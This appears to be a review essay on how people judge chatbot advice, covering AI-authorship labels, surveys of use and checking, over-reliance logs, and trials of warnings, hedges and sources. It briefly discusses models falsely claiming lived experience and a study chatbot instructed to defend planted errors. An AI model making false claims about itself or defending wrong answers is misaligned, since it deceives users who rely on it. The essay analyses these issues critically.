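A more recent test found that labels had less effect. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate advice to a friend facing a breakup, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label made no significant difference to any rating. The researchers excluded the 31% of the people who took part who couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author, but those who remained may not have paid much attention to the label either.

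The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page. This time, the AI label lowered ratings of the advice's overall quality and of how much its author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences. It also lowered ratings of the author's motivation to help, but this result narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold. In both experiments, participants rated GPT-4's advice higher in quality than people's, whichever label it had. The participants were judging advice to someone else, and the label might matter more to a person who was hurt and wanted comfort.

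### Whether the advice is right and whether the adviser cares

A reader who gives a low rating to a message labelled as AI may doubt the advice, or may accept it but think its author has never been through anything similar and doesn't care. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that feeling, caring and being emotionally invested in a relationship make human support effective, and that people see AI as incapable of all three. This fits the finding that people rated ChatGPT much lower for feelings than for intelligence.

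If people doubt only the adviser, an AI label should lower ratings of connection or authenticity but leave ratings of the advice unchanged. Medical advice is a useful comparison because people care both whether it is right and how a doctor treats them. Reis, Reis and Kunde, in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), showed people the same advice with different author labels. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the AI label lowered each rating in four studies.

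| Study | Ratings of the adviser | Ratings of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, personal situations | Connection, 0.57 | Accuracy, 0.22 |
| Osborne and Bailey, dating | Authenticity, 0.59 | Quality, 0.30; effectiveness, 0.45 |
| Festor and colleagues, breakups, second experiment | Similar experience, 0.28 | Overall quality, 0.26 |
| Reis and colleagues, medicine | Empathy, 0.27 | Reliability, 0.28 |

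The figures for Yin and colleagues can be calculated from the averages and standard deviations on the course page. Festor and colleagues report 0.21 for similar experience, but their averages and standard deviations give about 0.28.

In the first two studies, the label lowered people's opinion of the adviser more than their opinion of the advice. In the other two, it lowered both about equally, so people don't fully separate the two judgments. The measures are also imperfect. Yin and colleagues defined "accuracy" as how well a reply captured what the person said, so a reply could score highly and still give bad advice. Osborne and Bailey used a single ChatGPT answer to a question that contained the word "authentic", which may have drawn attention to that quality.

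Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, asked 1,454 people to imagine being patients who had posted a question on a medical forum. Each participant read a reply written by a doctor or ChatGPT, with its author labelled correctly or incorrectly. When people believed a doctor had written a reply, they trusted it about 0.36 points more on a five-point scale and rated it as more empathic. But when the labels were correct, ChatGPT's replies still scored higher than the doctors' for trust (3.58 against 3.12) and empathy (3.30 against 2.58).

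Exclusions make this comparison of labels less reliable. The researchers removed more than 1,000 people, including those who misidentified the stated author. That left 978 people who had been told a doctor wrote the reply and only 476 who had been told a chatbot did. If the groups started out equal in size, people in the chatbot groups were removed much more often, and those who remained may have differed from those removed in their views of AI.

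Trusting the same advice more when it is labeled as a doctor's can also be sensible. A reader who can't check the advice has some reason to think that a doctor makes fewer mistakes, or would be held responsible for them. Whether that is a good reason depends on how reliable doctors and models are on the question. None of these studies compared people's ratings with an independent score of the advice's accuracy, so they can't show whether the AI label made people's judgments better or worse.

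An AI label matters less when people are mainly evaluating an argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), AI-written messages about public policies moved readers' views by almost ten points on a 100-point scale. Telling readers that an AI had written the messages made no significant difference, although about 95% of those readers believed the label. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (2023), people rated advisers as less competent when they knew the advisers were AI, but there was no evidence that they rated the recommendations lower.

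### Choosing a person and preferring the model's reply

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI, and always told them truthfully which was which. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died, and chose a reply from a "human" or "AI" deck of cards. Across all four studies, with 691 people, participants chose a human between 57% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies as more empathetic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

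The AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. It was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when student research assistants wrote them, but only about 0.2 when they came from crisis responders and from members of the public whose replies earlier raters had found highly empathetic. When raters find a model more comforting than people, the main reason may therefore be that those people weren't very good at comforting.

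In the last study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or ChatGPT should reply to each. The researchers then had a stranger reply to a situation the participant had chosen for a human, and ChatGPT reply to one chosen for ChatGPT. The AI replies again scored higher, by about a quarter of a point. But each participant compared replies to two different situations. Participants may have saved the situations that mattered most to them for a human, and those may have been harder to answer well.

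People can have good reasons to choose a source whose replies they rate lower, so the combined result may not be the paradox that Wenger and colleagues call it. Someone whose father has died may want another person to know about it, and an AI reply can't provide that, however well written it is. Participants may also have been wrong about which replies they would like, in which case their caution was a mistake even by their own standards. The ratings can't separate these explanations, because nobody asked participants what they hoped to get from their choice.

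### Models that write as if they had lived

Models learn from text written by people who have bodies, families and pasts, so they can easily produce a sentence like "I remember how lonely the first week was." When a model produces it, the sentence is a false claim about the model, even if it accurately describes what many people feel.

Readers can't easily tell from a piece of advice whether its author has had a similar experience. Festor and colleagues took their texts from an earlier project that had told GPT-4 and human writers to sound human, and used the ones that earlier readers had found most convincing. They asked readers how far the author seemed "to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". GPT-4's texts scored about the same as people's in both experiments. Even readers told that an AI wrote the advice gave an average of 3.08 out of 5, slightly above the midpoint.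 Some of them may have been rating the tone of the advice, since they probably didn't all believe that the AI had been through a breakup.

People seem to discount shared feeling when they think it comes from a machine. Rubin and colleagues found that the effect of the AI label came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about the person and sharing their emotions. In Zhao's replication, the difference was clear for sharing and caring, but it was smaller for understanding and could have been due to chance. Wenger and colleagues had people and ChatGPT write replies that either expressed concern or shared in the person's experience. ChatGPT's lead was smaller for replies that shared in the experience.

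Real experience didn't give human writers much of an advantage in the study by Yin and colleagues. People mentioned their own experiences more often than Bing Chat did, but their replies made recipients feel less heard. A stranger's story about their own divorce, for example, can take attention away from the person who asked.

These experiments compared whole messages, so they can't isolate the effect of a false claim of experience. To test that, researchers would have to add a sentence such as "when I had this operation" to some copies of an answer and tell readers truthfully that a model wrote all of them. The claim might make the answer more persuasive, since a conversational style can weaken people's beliefs about what machines are like. It might also make readers suspicious of the rest of the answer, because they would know that at least one sentence was false.

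### What recovery from an operation is like

Someone about to have a hip replaced might ask a chatbot what recovery is like. The answer may mix several kinds of statement in the same confident tone. The examples in this table are invented.

| Part of the answer | Example | How the reader could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "Most patients at your hospital go home within three days." | Ask the hospital |
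| Instruction | "Going upstairs, lead with your good leg." | Ask a physiotherapist, then try it under supervision |
| Fact about other people's feelings | "Many patients say the nights are the hardest part." | Look for a survey of patients |
| Description of a feeling | "The new joint feels as if it belongs to someone else." | Wait until after the operation |

For the first two parts, the source doesn't need to have a human body. A model can repeat the usual length of stay from the hospital's leaflet as accurately as a former patient can, and perhaps more accurately than one who went home early. Instructions need more care, because the model can't observe how the reader moves, and a mistake on the stairs could cause a fall.

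Second-hand reports can also convey how often people feel something, and a model trained on thousands of accounts has an advantage here over a neighbour who has only her own. But the people who write about their recovery may not be typical. If one patient in ten has a bad recovery, and those patients are five times as likely as the others to describe it online, bad recoveries will make up about 36% of the accounts. A model trained on these accounts could make recovery seem much worse than it usually is without inventing anything. A survey that follows every patient avoids this problem, so it matters whether a claim about "many" patients comes from such a survey or from online accounts.

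The description of the joint, by contrast, can be faithful to what patients have written and still not convey what the feeling is like. It works by comparison, so it is most informative to someone who has felt something similar. A reader who had the other hip replaced five years ago learns a lot from "about the same as the first time". On Paul's view, someone who has never had a comparable experience can't learn what it will be like for them from any description, whether a former patient or a model wrote it.

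How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to do with the answer. Second-hand reports can tell them how long recovery usually takes and what patients struggle with, which is what they need to know to arrange time off work or help with shopping. If they are deciding whether to have the operation, they need to know how much the result will be worth to them. Much of that depends on things they already know, such as how badly the hip hurts and how much they miss walking. Paul's argument applies more strongly to an operation that would give hearing to someone born deaf, because that person has no similar experience to compare it with and may want different things afterwards.

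Most surgeons haven't been through the recovery themselves, but they know about it from what patients tell them and from watching patients heal, and they can examine this reader's hip. It would therefore be too cautious to reject everything said about recovery by a source that lacks the experience. A former patient has a memory that the reader can question. If the reader asks what it was like to put on socks in the second week, she can think back and answer, or say that she has forgotten. If few people have written about this, a model may make up a plausible reply, as one did with film details that viewers see but seldom write down.

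## Surveys and observations of people using chatbots

Participants in experiments usually consult a chatbot because a researcher has asked them to, and many cannot look anything up. In daily life, people choose their own questions and can check the answer, act on it or forget it. Researchers study this everyday use through surveys, which rely on people's own accounts of what they do with the answers, and through logs of clicks and keystrokes, which record part of their behavior.

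### How many people use chatbots for information

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. In the survey, 49% said they used chatbots, 42% used them to search for information and 20% used them to get medical advice. In August 2024, 33% said they had "ever used" a chatbot, but the 2026 question was whether people "ever use" one. Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up would count only under the 2024 wording, so use may have grown by more than the 16-point difference.

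In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% read these summaries but don't use chatbots.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

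Use is growing in other countries too. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The share who used AI to get information in a given week rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025.

### Different questions about trust

Gottfried and colleagues asked only non-users about the accuracy of chatbots. Of these, 45% said that "I don't trust them to give accurate information" was a major reason for not using them, and another 30% called it a minor one. Users were asked instead whether chatbots helped or hurt "how informed you are", and 58% said they helped while 10% said they hurt. People can feel better informed by wrong answers, so this doesn't show whether users think the answers are accurate.

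Surveys about health come closer to measuring how users judge reliability. Kikuchi and colleagues asked users how helpful the information was, while an earlier survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026), asked how accurate it was. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, asked how much people trusted AI tools to provide reliable information. Gallup asked whether people trusted the accuracy of AI health advice, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). All respondents in this table had used AI for health information.

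| Survey | What people rated | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | How accurate the information is | 18% highly accurate, 23% not too or not at all accurate |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | How much they trust AI tools to provide reliable health information | 69% a great deal or a fair amount |
| Gallup, reported in April 2026 | Whether they trust the accuracy of AI health information and advice | About 33% trust it, 34% distrust it, 33% neither |
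| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | How helpful the information is | 47% extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful |

The surveys offered different answer choices, which probably explains much of the gap between 18% and 69%. Pew's 18% leaves out the roughly 59% of users who gave neither a high nor a low rating. KFF's 69% includes everyone who trusted AI "a fair amount", and Gallup let people answer that they neither trusted nor distrusted it. Together, the surveys suggest that many users trust AI health advice to some extent, but few think it highly accurate.

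Users also appear to distinguish accuracy from ease when asked about accuracy directly. In the Pew survey from October 2025, 48% called chatbot health information highly convenient and 41% called it extremely or very easy to understand, while 18% called it highly accurate. But people's general opinion of chatbots may not determine how they react to a particular answer, which could still seem slightly truer if it is easy to read.

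Surveys of the whole public mostly measure the views of people who don't use chatbots for the task in question. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of people across its international survey trust news from chatbots, with 44% of users and 17% of non-users doing so. These figures imply that users are about 11% of the sample, close to the 10% who get news from chatbots each week. KFF found a larger gap for health, where 69% of users and 18% of non-users trust AI to provide reliable information.

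People who already trust chatbots are more likely to try them, and people who get good answers may come to trust them more. Both could also explain why, in the October 2025 survey, 45% of frequent users called chatbot health information highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. None of these surveys tested whether the answers people received were correct, so they can't show which group's opinion was more accurate.

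### How often people say they check

In the six-country survey from 2025, 54% of people had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the previous week. Of those, 33% said they always or often clicked the links in the answers, 37% sometimes did and 28% rarely or never did. Half said they trusted the answers. Many added that they checked answers about health or politics against other sources.

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of 27 markets, 4% of all respondents, including those who don't use chatbots for news, said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so about 44% of those users said they always or often clicked through, although rounding could put the true figure anywhere from 37% to 53%.

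Chatbot users don't always click links to check an answer. The most common reason they gave for clicking was wanting more detail (51%), although they were more likely than search or social media users to say they wanted to verify the news. A third of chatbot news users also asked chatbots to assess how reliable a news source was.

Follow-up visits to a doctor are equally hard to interpret. KFF found that 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Some were probably checking the AI's answer, but others may have been planning to go anyway, since 41% of AI health users said that looking things up before seeing a provider was a major reason for using AI.

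Younger people were less likely to follow up with a provider. KFF reports that 36% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health advice and that 21% had used it without following up, which is about 58% of these young users. This may have little to do with trust, because people who can't see a doctor may rely on an answer they would have preferred to check. Among AI health users under 30, 38% said a major reason for using it was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

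Surveys of work and general use suggest that checking is less common. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. The paper doesn't give the wording of either question. If employees in the KPMG study were asked whether they had ever skipped a check, the 66% would include people who usually check.

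Even an accurate count of checks wouldn't show who was careless. Suppose the tenant checks only ten of 100 answers, but those ten concern court dates and large sums of money. Another user checks 40 answers about recipes and films but none of the answers about court dates. The second user checks four times as many answers but is much more exposed to a serious mistake.

### Actions that go with keeping or catching errors

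In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people from two universities used a chatbot on their own computers. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Participants had 15 minutes for each task and could also use a search engine.

The researchers planted plausible errors in the answers of a chatbot based on GPT-4, an older model. In one task, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, and the chatbot defended a wrong ranking. In a second, they summarised a scientific article of about 700 words, and the chatbot's version contained 11 errors. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the chatbot gave 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices.

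For the article and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in the participant's work. They then split the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar segments, and looked for groups that came mostly from people with high or low scores. The table shows the five patterns they describe.

| Task | People with high over-reliance | People with low over-reliance |
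|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Article and trip | No matching pattern | Scrolled through the task page at the start, apparently to read it |
| Survival ranking | Went back to the chatbot before placing each item | Looked at the chatbot's answer, then placed a series of items without going back |
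| Article | Scrolled around and pasted a long passage near the end | Went to particular places in the text and typed or deleted words |
| Survival ranking | Paused for a long time, typed and deleted words in a question to the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |

The last pattern suggests that doubt alone doesn't protect people from errors. These participants paused, which Liu and colleagues interpret as hesitation, and still adopted the wrong ranking. But the pattern comes from only nine people, and researchers can't tell from a log whether someone doubts an answer, is tired, or is reading carefully.

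People who paste more of a chatbot's writing keep more of its errors partly because they copy more text. Pasting whole paragraphs copies every error in them, while a shorter plan written by the user has less room for errors, even if the user didn't notice any. The number of errors in the final text therefore depends on how much of the chatbot's writing people used as well as how carefully they judged it.

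The survival task has a different problem. Its score was based on how much further participants were from the experts' ranking with the chatbot than without it. Two people who copied the chatbot's whole answer could therefore get very different scores, because copying a wrong ranking worsened the result more for someone who was good at the task alone than for someone who was bad at it.

The analysis was also exploratory. The software found 154 groups of similar behaviour, of which 54 passed tests for consistency, and only 18 of those were clearly associated with high or low over-reliance. Most of the patterns appeared in only one task. Liu and colleagues hope that software could eventually use such signs to warn people while they work, but it would first need to detect over-reliance in new people doing new tasks.

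Participants also knew that researchers were recording them. The instructions told them to use the chatbot and warned that they might be paid less if they didn't take the experiment seriously. A company that runs a chatbot can log ordinary use without this pressure. It can see whether users open a cited page or ask for a source, but it may not see them search in another browser or call a friend. Unless someone grades the answers for accuracy, the company also can't tell from its logs whether a user who didn't check had accepted something false.

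### People with goals of their own

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people who use AI to reach a goal, such as getting a rental deposit back, rather than to evaluate the chatbot. It focuses mainly on chatbots that represent an organisation, such as an airline's customer service assistant or a hospital's medical assistant. People may have good reason to trust these more, because the organisation should know its own rules.

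Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. People evidently can't rely on an organisation's chatbot to match its published rules, but one case doesn't show how often they conflict.

Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps that studies often merge: scepticism (recognising that an answer might be wrong), verification (trying to check it, successfully or not) and reliance (using it or not). A person can doubt an answer but use it anyway because checking takes too long, or reject it without finding a specific mistake.

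All 18 studies in the table in their review examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When a warning makes people follow less wrong advice, researchers therefore often have to guess whether people became more doubtful, checked more or followed less advice of every kind. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measures. In one study in the review, people choosing a car were more satisfied with a search tool based on a language model than with traditional search, even when the tool's errors led them to worse decisions.

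Direct studies of organisations' own chatbots in real use are rare, according to the review. Most of the 18 studies used simulated advice or assigned tasks, so the researchers chose the participants' goals. A participant planning a trip to Copenhagen for an experiment might check the advice more carefully if they had to pay for the hotel.

### The errors that people notice

In December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser and colleagues collected written answers from 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience of hallucinations. Of the 187 who used language models, 82% knew about hallucinations and 68% said they had encountered one.

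More participants had probably encountered hallucinations than reported them, because people can report only the errors they notice. Among those who reported hallucinations, 58% said the main sign was poor content, such as an inconsistent answer. A false answer that was fluent and consistent would lack this sign. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Missed errors matter for trust because people who catch only the obvious ones may conclude that they are good at catching errors in general.

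When people did learn about hallucinations, their trust stayed the same for 49%, fell slightly for 20% and fell significantly for 31%. Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the situation instead of losing it altogether, but only 11% of participants said they consciously did this. Unchanged trust may be well calibrated or may mean that someone ignored a warning sign, and nobody measured how reliable the models were for these people's tasks.

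One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70 to 80% when the information had to be correct. Higher stakes should make a person want to be surer before acting, but they don't make the answer less likely to be right. Although this participant may have been describing a sensible policy of checking important answers, the same words in a trust questionnaire would look like two different opinions about the model's reliability.

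The survey itself changed some people's trust. It included an example of a hallucination, and one participant responded, "Damn, now I have even less trust." The survey recruited participants through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not hold for the general public. Open-ended answers like these are more useful for learning why people trust or check chatbot output than for estimating how many do.

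People can also miss errors when they are asked to find them. Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators knew they were assessing models but still judged well-formed wrong answers credible, especially in the denser tasks. Subtler distortions of meaning, sometimes with plausible citations, replaced obvious factual mistakes. The researchers also report that checking answers is becoming more work. An evaluator who has to trace every citation in a long answer may settle for checking whether the citations look right, and someone using a chatbot for a practical problem, such as a tenant with a job and a deadline, has even less time to check.

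### Whether people who report caution act cautiously

The best test would be to ask people how they check answers and then record them using chatbots as they normally do. Liu and colleagues came closest, by asking participants to describe their strategy after each task. One participant with low over-reliance asked the chatbot about conditions on the moon and used the information to rank the items. Another, with high over-reliance, asked the chatbot for a ranking and discussed "some controversial points" with it before settling on an order.

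The second strategy, discussing errors with the chatbot, couldn't help because the researchers had told the chatbot to defend them. Yet someone who used it could truthfully say in a survey that they question a chatbot's answers. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, asking follow-up questions was the most common way people used chatbots for news, reported by 42% of users. Some of them may count those questions as checks.

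People's confidence in their ability to judge AI output is also a poor guide to how well they do it. In May, KFF (2026) asked people how confident they were that they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI. Among those who used AI for health information at least monthly, 69% were very or somewhat confident, compared with 51% of those who used it less often or never. Yet participants in studies by Steyvers and colleagues and by Bean and colleagues did little better than chance at identifying a model's correct answers or suggestions. The comparison is imperfect because those studies used older models and people who look things up could do better.

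KFF suggests that this confidence may explain why few social media and AI users verify what they read. But its verification figures cover only people who use social media for health information, 36% of whom follow up with a doctor every time or most of the time. The figures don't show how often AI users check what they read, or whether confident users check less.

When people describe their own caution, they most often say that they check more when the stakes are high. This claim appears in both the six-country survey and the answers collected by Ryser and colleagues, but it is also hard to confirm. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the type of content to see whether people checked some kinds of answers more closely than others. A study limited to medical questions can't show that people check medical answers more than recipes.

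The effort that checking takes may matter as much as people's attitude toward it. A tenant who intends to check every legal answer may still skip the one that would take an hour to find in the statute. Nearly half of the people offered Liao and Sundar's optional checking button clicked it, which is more than the share who regularly verify AI content in the EY survey. However, clicking once in an experiment is much easier than checking regularly for months. Yazan and colleagues' experiment on the decision to verify also recorded whether people checked, instead of asking them whether they usually do.

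## Trials of warnings, stated uncertainty, sources and checking

Developers can try to help people catch a chatbot's mistakes by adding a warning, having the chatbot state its uncertainty, showing its sources or making its answers easier to check. To find out whether such an aid works, a trial needs to measure how much it reduces acceptance of both wrong and right answers. Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, and a warning lowers these figures to 40% and 70%. The gap is still 30 points, so the warning has made people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had still accepted 90% of right answers, the gap would have grown to 50 points.

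Some trials can provide only one of these numbers. Liao and Sundar's test of a checking button, for instance, used only false answers.

### General warnings

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Researchers in Germany tested a similar notice on 508 people in October 2023 and published the results in 2026. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, and read a conversation in which a chatbot called ChatAI discussed the health risks. Before reading the conversation, one randomly chosen group saw a notice that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

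The notice made no significant difference to how trustworthy people found ChatAI or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered ratings of ChatAI's objectivity, but by less than the smallest difference the researchers had decided in advance would matter. More than half the participants failed a question that tested whether they had noticed what they were told about the data, but excluding them didn't change the results. Ratings were much more strongly associated with people's general attitude to chatbots than with the notice.

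However, everything ChatAI wrote was correct, so even a warning that made people doubt only false statements would have had no effect in this experiment. The result shows that the notice did little damage to trust in correct information, but not whether it protects people from errors.

A second experiment, with 1,059 people, compared sources and formats instead of warnings. People found the same information more credible when it supposedly came from a scientist (5.38 on a seven-point scale) than from ChatAI (4.96). They also rated both sources as more objective when the text appeared bit by bit, as in a live chat, than when it appeared all at once. The format affected perceived objectivity about twice as much as the warning had.

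An older experiment, reported in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), included false answers. GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each of 54 questions: a correct one, one with subtle falsehoods and one with obvious falsehoods. For one question, the correct answer gave a colour as white, the subtle version changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the obvious version changed it to neon green and claimed that the world's space agencies were keeping this secret. Each of 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

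| Type of answer | Rated accuracy without warning | Rated accuracy with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers and left ratings of correct ones unchanged, so people got slightly better at telling them apart. They still judged only 32% of the subtly false answers to be inaccurate with the warning, compared with 25% without it. The warning did not change how often they liked and shared false answers.

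In both experiments on warnings, people trusted correct information about equally with or without a warning. But Nahar and colleagues put their warning beside every answer, and two-thirds of those answers were false. People who see the same warning under hundreds of mostly correct answers may stop reading it.

### Phrases that express doubt

Unlike a standing notice, a phrase such as "I'm not sure" can flag a particular answer as uncertain. People respond strongly to these phrases even when they have no other information to judge by. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

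*Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measures these rates with a trivia game. Players see a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and only the opening words of an AI's reply. They either rely on the hidden answer or say they will look it up later. They gain a point for relying on a right answer, lose one for relying on a wrong answer and get nothing for choosing to look it up. Because players never see the answer, the game isolates the effect of the opening words, but it can't show whether those words help people reject wrong answers in particular.

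*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The bottom row of the table shows how often people who didn't see the AI's answers gave the same ones.

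| Group | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 67% | 89% | 22 points |
| AI with first-person hedges | 52% | 90% | 38 points |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 60% | 89% | 29 points |
| No AI | 35% | 78% | 43 points |

In the researchers' planned analysis, first-person hedges raised people's overall accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller improvement that could have been due to chance. First-person hedges also cut acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points without reducing acceptance of right ones, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers hadn't planned to analyze right and wrong answers separately.

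This result is surprising because the researchers had placed the hedges at random, so an answer that began with "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than one that didn't. The hedges probably helped by sending people to better sources. In the group with first-person hedges, people said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. One participant wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google". People who had to rely on their own knowledge couldn't have benefited this way.

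The two kinds of hedge also seem to have worked differently. An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of the answer it was attached to by 15 points when the answer was wrong and 12 points when it was right, so it mostly made people warier of the answer whether or not it was right. A first-person hedge lowered acceptance by about eight points for wrong answers and three or four points for right ones. People in the first-person group also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge (56%, compared with 67% in the group that saw no hedges). Reading "I'm not sure" a few times may have made them more careful with every answer. These comparisons rest on few questions, so they are only suggestive.

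People were less willing to use the system again when it hedged in the first person, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 when it never hedged. Developers who want people to come back therefore have a reason to avoid the kind of hedge that helped them most.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar penalty. They had 50 people play the trivia game with two AI agents. One agent used only confident and moderately confident phrases, and the other used only moderately confident and unsure ones. When asked, 74% wanted to play another round with the confident agent and 40% with the unsure one.

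The same experiment showed that the meaning of a phrase depends on the other phrases an agent uses. Both agents used moderate phrases such as "I think it's", but players relied on these about five percentage points more often when they came from the agent that usually sounded unsure. People also rely on moderate phrases about 59% of the time in mathematics and algebra, compared with about 51% in philosophy, religion and law. A developer therefore can't assume that "I think" will convey the same probability in every chatbot and on every subject.

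Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" had much less effect, raising reliance by 1.7% on average. Zhou and colleagues also state that people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent, but that figure compares players with different opinions of the agent, so it doesn't measure the effect of a greeting.

### When a stated probability helps

Hedges placed at random can make people check more answers, but they don't help people choose which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the user checks only the 25 that come with a hedge. If the hedges fall at random, about five of those 25 answers will be wrong, and the user will miss the other 15 errors. Now suppose the chatbot hedges on 12 of its wrong answers and 13 of its right ones. The user still checks 25 answers but finds 12 errors. Of the answers without a hedge, about 11% are now wrong instead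 of 20%.

In this second case, the hedges have an AUC of about 0.72, which is far from perfect, but they still more than double the number of errors found. Good calibration alone would not achieve this, because a chatbot that called all 100 answers "80% sure" would be perfectly calibrated if 80 were right, yet its hedges would not distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

As Steyvers and colleagues found with older models, internal confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones at least this well. But users benefit only if the answer's wording reflects that confidence, and measurements of internal confidence don't show how closely the wording of a current model's ordinary replies tracks its accuracy.

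To measure that, researchers need to know how sure a phrase sounds to people. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a way to collect phrases for people to rate. The researchers told a model to write 50 versions of one answer, for example that Ken Noda was 20 when the Reagans invited him to perform at the White House. Ten were to sound highly confident, and the rest were to range from moderate confidence down to declining to reply. People then rated how sure the phrases sounded. Such ratings let researchers compare how sure a model's answers sound with how often they are right.

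According to Zhou and colleagues, people rarely override a plain statement such as "The answer is", so they treat the absence of a hedge much like a claim of certainty. If a model doesn't hedge when its internal confidence is low, users will place too much trust in the answers they should check. Matching the wording to internal confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues suggest, could reduce this problem.

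### Sources, explanations and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and clickable sources on 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answers came from ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and half of them were right. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links but not run their own searches.

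| Shown with the answer | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 67% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 83% | 78% | −5 points |
| Sources | 68% | 73% | +5 points |
| Explanation and sources | 77% | 80% | +3 points |

People who saw only the answer did worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

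Sources were the only addition that reduced acceptance of wrong answers (by 10 points) while increasing acceptance of right ones (by 6 points). Explanations alone increased acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points and of right answers by 11. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between these two increases, so the larger one for right answers is only a hint that explanations also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

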